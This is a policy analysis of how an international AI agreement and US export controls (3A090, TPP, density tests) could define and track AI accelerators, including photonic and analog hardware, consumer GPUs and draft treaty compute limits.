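Jiang (2026) reports in *Facing US chip curbs, China launches photonics lab to power AI* that Zou Weiwen, who directs a new photonic computing laboratory in Shanghai, believes researchers must still overcome fundamental scientific challenges before the hardware reaches its theoretical performance. Consistent with this, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* finds that the nearest market for firms pursuing optical computation has been communication. Ulmann and colleagues would credit an analog machine with an advantage only if it beat the best digital one on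 a fully specified task after counting all overheads, but most of the efficiency figures above are projections.

Training is probably the largest obstacle for analog and photonic hardware. The standard method, backpropagation, sends error signals backwards through the network, and small mismatches between analog devices corrupt them. Ulmann and colleagues describe alternatives in which each device adjusts its own weight by comparing two states of the circuit. The photonic core in *120 GOPS Photonic tensor core in thin-film lithium niobate* was trained on the device, but only to sort images of 112 by 112 pixels.

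Analog hardware that only runs models could still generate the answers for reinforcement learning, as inference-only digital chips can. The weights change throughout reinforcement learning, so fast photonic modulators would suit it better than memory cells that wear out with repeated rewriting.

There are also reasons to prepare early. Zou calls photonic computing "an important pathway for achieving breakthroughs in computing power", and Jiang links the laboratory to China's efforts to get around US technology controls and limits on power. *China opens photonic computing lab to bypass US chip curbs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Lightelligence is backing the laboratory. A country that cannot buy enough GPUs or HBM has more reason than Google or Microsoft to accept an awkward alternative. The software obstacle is also shrinking, since the processors from Lightmatter and from Meyer and colleagues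 both work with PyTorch. Q.ANT plans to sell complete systems in the second half of 2027.

Scher and Thiergart suggest that superintelligent AI might invent new ways to make advanced semiconductors, bypassing the factories that inspectors watch. They think decades of technical progress could then happen in months, and that designing verification for that situation now is probably futile. If they are right, a forecast based on the past pace of analog research could be badly wrong, and factory tracking would be among the first methods to fail.

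Commercial buyers will wait until new hardware is cheaper than GPUs, but a state that wants to cheat might accept hardware that is several times worse if nobody counts it. New hardware is currently much worse than that. Hiding ordinary Ascend chips would be much easier than building a secret photonic cluster of equal computing power.

### What scale of deployment would matter?

The table shows how many devices it would take to perform 10²⁶ or 10²⁴ operations in 90 days at 30% of their rated speed. It ignores differences in precision and assumes that the new machines could train AI models at all, which favors them.

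| Hardware | Operations a second | Devices for 10²⁶ operations | Devices for 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 (8-bit) | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 22,000 | 220 |
| Lightmatter processor | 6.6 × 10¹³ | 650,000 | 6,500 |
| Microsoft optical computer, present | 2.6 × 10¹⁰ | 1.7 billion | 17 million |
| Microsoft optical computer, projected | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 107 | 1 |

Existing laboratory machines don't matter under any of the proposed limits on training. A few thousand processors like Lightmatter's would begin to matter under the lowest limit, 10²⁴ operations, if someone found a way to train on them. Under a limit of 10²⁶ operations, new hardware would matter only if it were mass-produced.

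Each of Microsoft's projected machines would draw about 800 watts, so 107 of them would use about 86 kilowatts and fit in an ordinary building. Inspectors would have almost no chance of finding them from outside, and missing a single small production run could break the agreement.

A treaty body could therefore base its warning level on what new hardware can do as well as on how much of it is made. Under a 10²⁶ limit, it might start tracking a new type of hardware once a factory could deliver 2,000 H100-equivalents of it a year, about a tenth of what a 90-day run would need. Under a 10²⁴ limit, the same rule would set the threshold at about 20, which one pilot line might exceed. The first analog machine to train a language model with a billion weights would justify a review however few were made, because it would show that the main technical obstacle had been overcome. Inspectors would then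 need to visit the pilot lines while there were still few of them, provided the agreement's definition of an accelerator covered such machines.

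## How should an agreement define the hardware it covers?

An agreement should define covered hardware mainly by a cluster's computing power, regardless of the technology it uses. Lists of chips go out of date, and a definition based on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would already miss about half of Huawei's new accelerators. But a limit low enough to catch small hidden clusters would also cover some ordinary computers, and chip designers tend to build products that fall just below any limit a government sets.

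### Four kinds of definition

A list of named chips is the easiest definition to apply, because an inspector only has to identify the chip and look it up, but every new chip is exempt until someone adds it to the list.

A performance threshold covers any chip above a set speed, including chips not yet designed. To apply it, inspectors need to know each chip's true speed, which the designer may understate.

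Physical features are easier to check. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, suggest recognising current AI chips by their large HBM capacity and matrix-multiplication circuits, though they expect designs to change. The Ascend 950PR probably has no HBM, so a definition that requires it would be too narrow. Defining covered chips by their matrix-multiplication circuits alone would be too broad, because many phones and laptops have them.

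The last option is to test what a machine can do, for example by timing how long it takes to train an agreed model. The same test works for electronic and optical chips. But it could understate what the machine can do if the operator slows it down or its software is immature.

### Total processing performance

The US export-control entry for AI chips, 3A090, uses total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula:

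TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × bit length of the numbers multiplied.

The 2 follows the industry habit of counting each multiply-and-add step as two operations. In practice, one can take the speed from a data sheet and multiply it by the bit length:

- Nvidia H100: 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second × 16 = 15,824
- Ascend 950DT: 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second × 8 = 8,000

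Multiplying by the bit length stops a chip from looking faster just because it works with shorter numbers. The H100 does about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so its TPP is almost the same at both bit lengths.

If a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest value counts. Suppose Huawei redesigned the 950DT to do 4,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second but left its 8-bit speed unchanged. Its TPP would double to 16,000, so a TPP limit would count the low-precision gains that Huawei is planning.

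### How Nvidia designed chips to fit the rules

The first version of 3A090 appeared in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It covered a chip only if it was fast at arithmetic and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept the AI arithmetic speed of the A100 and H100 but had slower links to other chips.

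A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explained that some chips outside the rule offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The bureau dropped the link-speed condition, which brought the A800 and H800 under the export controls.

It also wanted to stop buyers from combining many small chips, so it added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the processor dies in square millimetres. The H100 has a die of 814 square millimetres and a density of about 19. If Nvidia cut the design into four, each quarter would have a TPP of only 3,956, but its density would still be 19. A chip now falls under the entry if it meets any of these four tests:

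| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

Nvidia then designed the H20, which had a TPP of 148 × 16 = 2,368, just under the 2,400 threshold, and a density of about 2.9, just under the 3.2 threshold. It therefore met none of the four tests, and the US government had to restrict it separately in 2025.

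An agreement could weaken this incentive by counting the total TPP of each cluster, which doesn't depend on whether individual chips fall above or below a threshold. For example, a hundred H20s have the TPP of about 15 H100s.

### Does the US entry cover analog and optical chips?

The two paragraphs on processors apply only to integrated circuits "having one or more digital processing units". The 2022 version also counted analog, optical and quantum units, treating each operation as eight bits long, but the 2023 revision removed the paragraph that covered them. A purely analog or optical chip is therefore outside the present limits, however fast it is.

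The entry is less clear about hybrid chips. A note lists in-memory processors and custom chips among the chips the entry can cover. The TPP formula adds up "all processing units on the integrated circuit", without repeating the word "digital". A regulator could argue that one small digital unit brings the chip's optical multiplications into the total, and the designer could argue that it doesn't.

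The density tests also have a gap because they count only silicon with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind used in processes of about 16 nanometres and finer. Peking University's analog equation solver was made with a 40-nanometre process, so it probably has no such silicon and therefore no density to calculate.

Other US entries cover some unusual hardware. The *Commerce Control List* of 2001 listed optical and neural-network integrated circuits, and a separate entry, 4A004, has long covered neural and optical computers. But the US definition of an optical computer requires its logic elements to be optical devices coupled directly to each other. Many photonic processors convert their results to electrical signals after each step, so they may not qualify. An agreement would do better to cover any device that multiplies matrices, by whatever physical means.

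### The draft by Scher and colleagues

Scher and colleagues drafted a full treaty, led by the United States and China, to prevent the development of superintelligent AI. It defines AI chips as chips designed mainly for AI and made with a process of 28 nanometres or finer. The definition can also include other hardware that works well for AI.

The main limit would require any cluster of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, or more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, to be in a declared and monitored facility. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers total more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they work together on a job. Two servers with eight H100s each would be exempt, but three such servers in one building would not.

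The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and further training of existing models above 10²³. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the plan in writing. Operators could not reduce their total by using lower-precision numbers. A run of 10²⁴ 4-bit operations would count as 10²⁴, although it is equivalent to 2.5 × 10²³ operations at 16 bits.

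Sixteen H100s could reach 10²² operations in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years, assuming 8-bit arithmetic at half the rated speed. An exempt cluster could therefore do some training that requires approval, but would take a long time to complete a banned run.

Inspectors would also track new chips from the foundry onwards, and any plant whose chips they could not track would have to stop making AI chips until they could. If Beijing kept inspectors out of SMIC, for example, SMIC would have to stop making Ascend chips but could keep making phone processors. If the treaty's annexes defined AI chips by their HBM, SMIC could also keep making the Ascend 950PR.

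The draft deals with new hardware partly by restricting research on better AI chips and on ways to manufacture them. A technical body would decide which projects to ban and which to monitor. The reasons Scher and colleagues give are that more efficient chips would make data centres easier to hide, and that new manufacturing methods could produce chips that inspectors don't track. They would also consider restricting research on consumer hardware that trains AI efficiently.

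### Limits in the other drafts

Koopmanschap and Barten compare this draft with *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre. The cluster sizes and times in the table below assume H100s running at their full 16-bit speed.

| Draft | Training banned above | Training regulated above | Clusters regulated above | Time for a cluster at that limit to reach the ban |
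|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ operations | 10²² operations | 16 H100s | 2 years |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | No limit given | No limit given | Not applicable |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | About 100 H100s | 320 years |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | About 1,000 H100s | 32 years |

Miotti and colleagues would also ban clusters larger than about 10,000 H100s, and Aguirre would ban those above about 100,000.

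The higher limits interfere less with ordinary computing and are easier to enforce, since outsiders struggle to find sites with far fewer than 10,000 H100s. Scher and colleagues chose lower limits because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and better algorithms keep reducing the amount needed.

The drafts by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre state their cluster limits in operations per second, so they also have to specify a bit length. A limit of 10¹⁷ operations per second would allow 100 Ascend 950PRs if it counted 8-bit operations, but 200 if it counted 16-bit operations and the chip did those half as fast. TPP avoids this problem because it multiplies operations per second by bit length.

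### Three test cases

A definition based on speed would easily cover the 950PR, whose TPP of 8,000 is well above the US limit of 4,800, whatever memory it uses. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a group of 11 would need monitoring because together they have 1,408 gigabytes of memory, although they have less computing capacity than six H100s.

Consumer graphics cards are harder to classify. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, does about 660 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 5,285, a third of an H100's. Because Nvidia doesn't market it for data centres, 3A090 allows its export to China without an ordinary licence if the seller notifies the US government and the government doesn't object. Gaming cards with a TPP below 4,800 are exempt altogether.

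Forty-eight RTX 4090s would exceed the limit of 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues argue that hobbyists would rarely reach that limit because 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. But at the launch price of $1,599 each, 48 RTX 4090s cost about $77,000. A gaming café or an animation studio could own that many without training a model.

Someone could also break the agreement with a pool of consumer cards. About 650 RTX 4090s could complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations in 90 days at 30% of their rated speed, if their connections were fast enough. Cards linked over the internet would count as one cluster under the draft, but inspectors would have trouble finding them. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer cards out of their analysis, but warn that training methods that need less communication could make such pools practical.

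The last case is Lightmatter's photonic processor, which attaches to an ordinary server. Its TPP is 65.5 × 16 = 1,048, below every US limit. Exceeding the limit of 16 H100s would take 242 of them, or 31 full servers. The processor would probably count as an AI chip under the draft, because its package includes digital electronics with 50 billion transistors, almost certainly made with a process finer than 28 nanometres.

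The wording of a definition could exclude powerful hardware, such as Microsoft's projected optical computer. One machine would do 400,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, giving it a TPP of 3.2 million, or about that of 200 H100s. But it would calculate with light and analog electronics, perhaps without any processor made at 28 nanometres or finer. If it had no such processor, neither 3A090 nor the draft's definition of an AI chip would cover it.

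| Definition | Ascend 950PR | Gaming cards | Photonic processor | Ordinary computers covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of named chips | Missed until added | Missed unless listed | Missed until added | None |
| HBM | Missed | Missed | Missed | Few |
| Matrix circuits | Covered | Covered | Depends on the wording | Many phones and laptops |
| US entry 3A090 | Covered | Only the fastest, with exceptions | Missed | Few |
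| Scher and colleagues' cluster limit | Covered from 11 chips | Covered from 48 RTX 4090s | Probably covered from 242 | Some gaming cafés and studios |
| Training test | Covered | Covered if they can train together | Missed until it can train | Some large groups of ordinary servers |

### Keeping the definition current

Governments have replaced a measure of computing power before. In December 2005, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate export controls, agreed on a new formula for computer performance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) added it to US rules four months later.

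Scher and colleagues would give this work to a permanent technical body. In an emergency, its director could immediately change the training limits, the size of covered clusters or the boundaries of restricted research. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the treaty's Executive Council approved it. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, and each would have a veto.

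The emergency powers don't extend to the definition of an AI chip. If Huawei announced a fast optical accelerator that fell outside the definition, China could block an amendment to include it, and the United States could do the same for one from Google.

Advance notice would give the technical body more time. Under the US exception for gaming cards, the government has 25 days to object to a proposed export, and the seller can go ahead if it doesn't. An agreement could require designers to give similar notice before they manufacture a new chip. The requirement would work only if designers accept that the rule applies to their products.

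Another approach is to cover a chip until someone shows that it should be exempt. Since 2025, the US has required foundries and packaging companies to presume that any logic chip made at about 16 nanometres or finer is a controlled AI chip. They can rebut the presumption with a data sheet from an approved designer, or by showing that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

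This presumption would work well on the test cases. The 950PR has about 800 square millimetres of processor dies. At about 90 million transistors per square millimetre, typical of a 7-nanometre process, they would hold about 72 billion transistors, so the chip would be covered even without HBM. If its electronics used a fine enough process, Lightmatter's processor would also be covered until a data sheet showed its low TPP. Peking University's 40-nanometre solver would still not be covered, so an agreement would need a separate presumption for chips that calculate in new ways.

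Covering new chips by default would also stop either country from keeping its own new chip outside the rules by vetoing an amendment. But each could refuse to exempt the other's harmless products, so disputes over exemptions would need a deadline and perhaps a neutral test.

### Costs to privacy, trade and research

The loss of privacy is greatest if the limits fall over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given AI capability by a factor of three each year. If the cluster limit fell at the same rate, it would drop from 16 H100s to 0.6 of an H100 after three years, which is less than two RTX 4090s. Inspectors would then have to monitor private homes, which Scher and colleagues consider undesirable and perhaps impossible. This is one reason they want to restrict research on algorithms.

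A definition disrupts trade less if it is clear and stable. Companies complained that the 2022 US rule was so complex that small firms might stop legal exports to be safe. The bureau disagreed, but simplified the speed calculation and replaced a catch-all clause with a list of nine product categories. It estimated that the reporting requirements of the 2025 foundry rule and related exceptions would add only 1,704 submissions and 385 hours of work, but this doesn't include delayed sales. In April 2026 the government moved a deadline in the approval process for chip designers from 13 April to 31 December, according to the Federal Register.

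Companies want time to adapt to a new definition, but buyers can use that time to stockpile. For this reason, the bureau rejected a six-month delay to its 2022 rule. Chinese companies later used such a window to stockpile foreign HBM. An agreement could require parties to register chips from the day a change is announced, and give them longer to move the chips into monitored facilities.

The research restrictions would probably be the hardest to negotiate. Scher and colleagues estimate that the main AI hardware companies employ about a million people, so they suggest monitoring companies instead of individuals. A freeze on better chip designs would also leave Huawei about four years behind Nvidia, and Beijing would have little reason to accept that. A milder rule could let laboratories continue their research but require them to report any new type of hardware that trains a language model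 above an agreed size.
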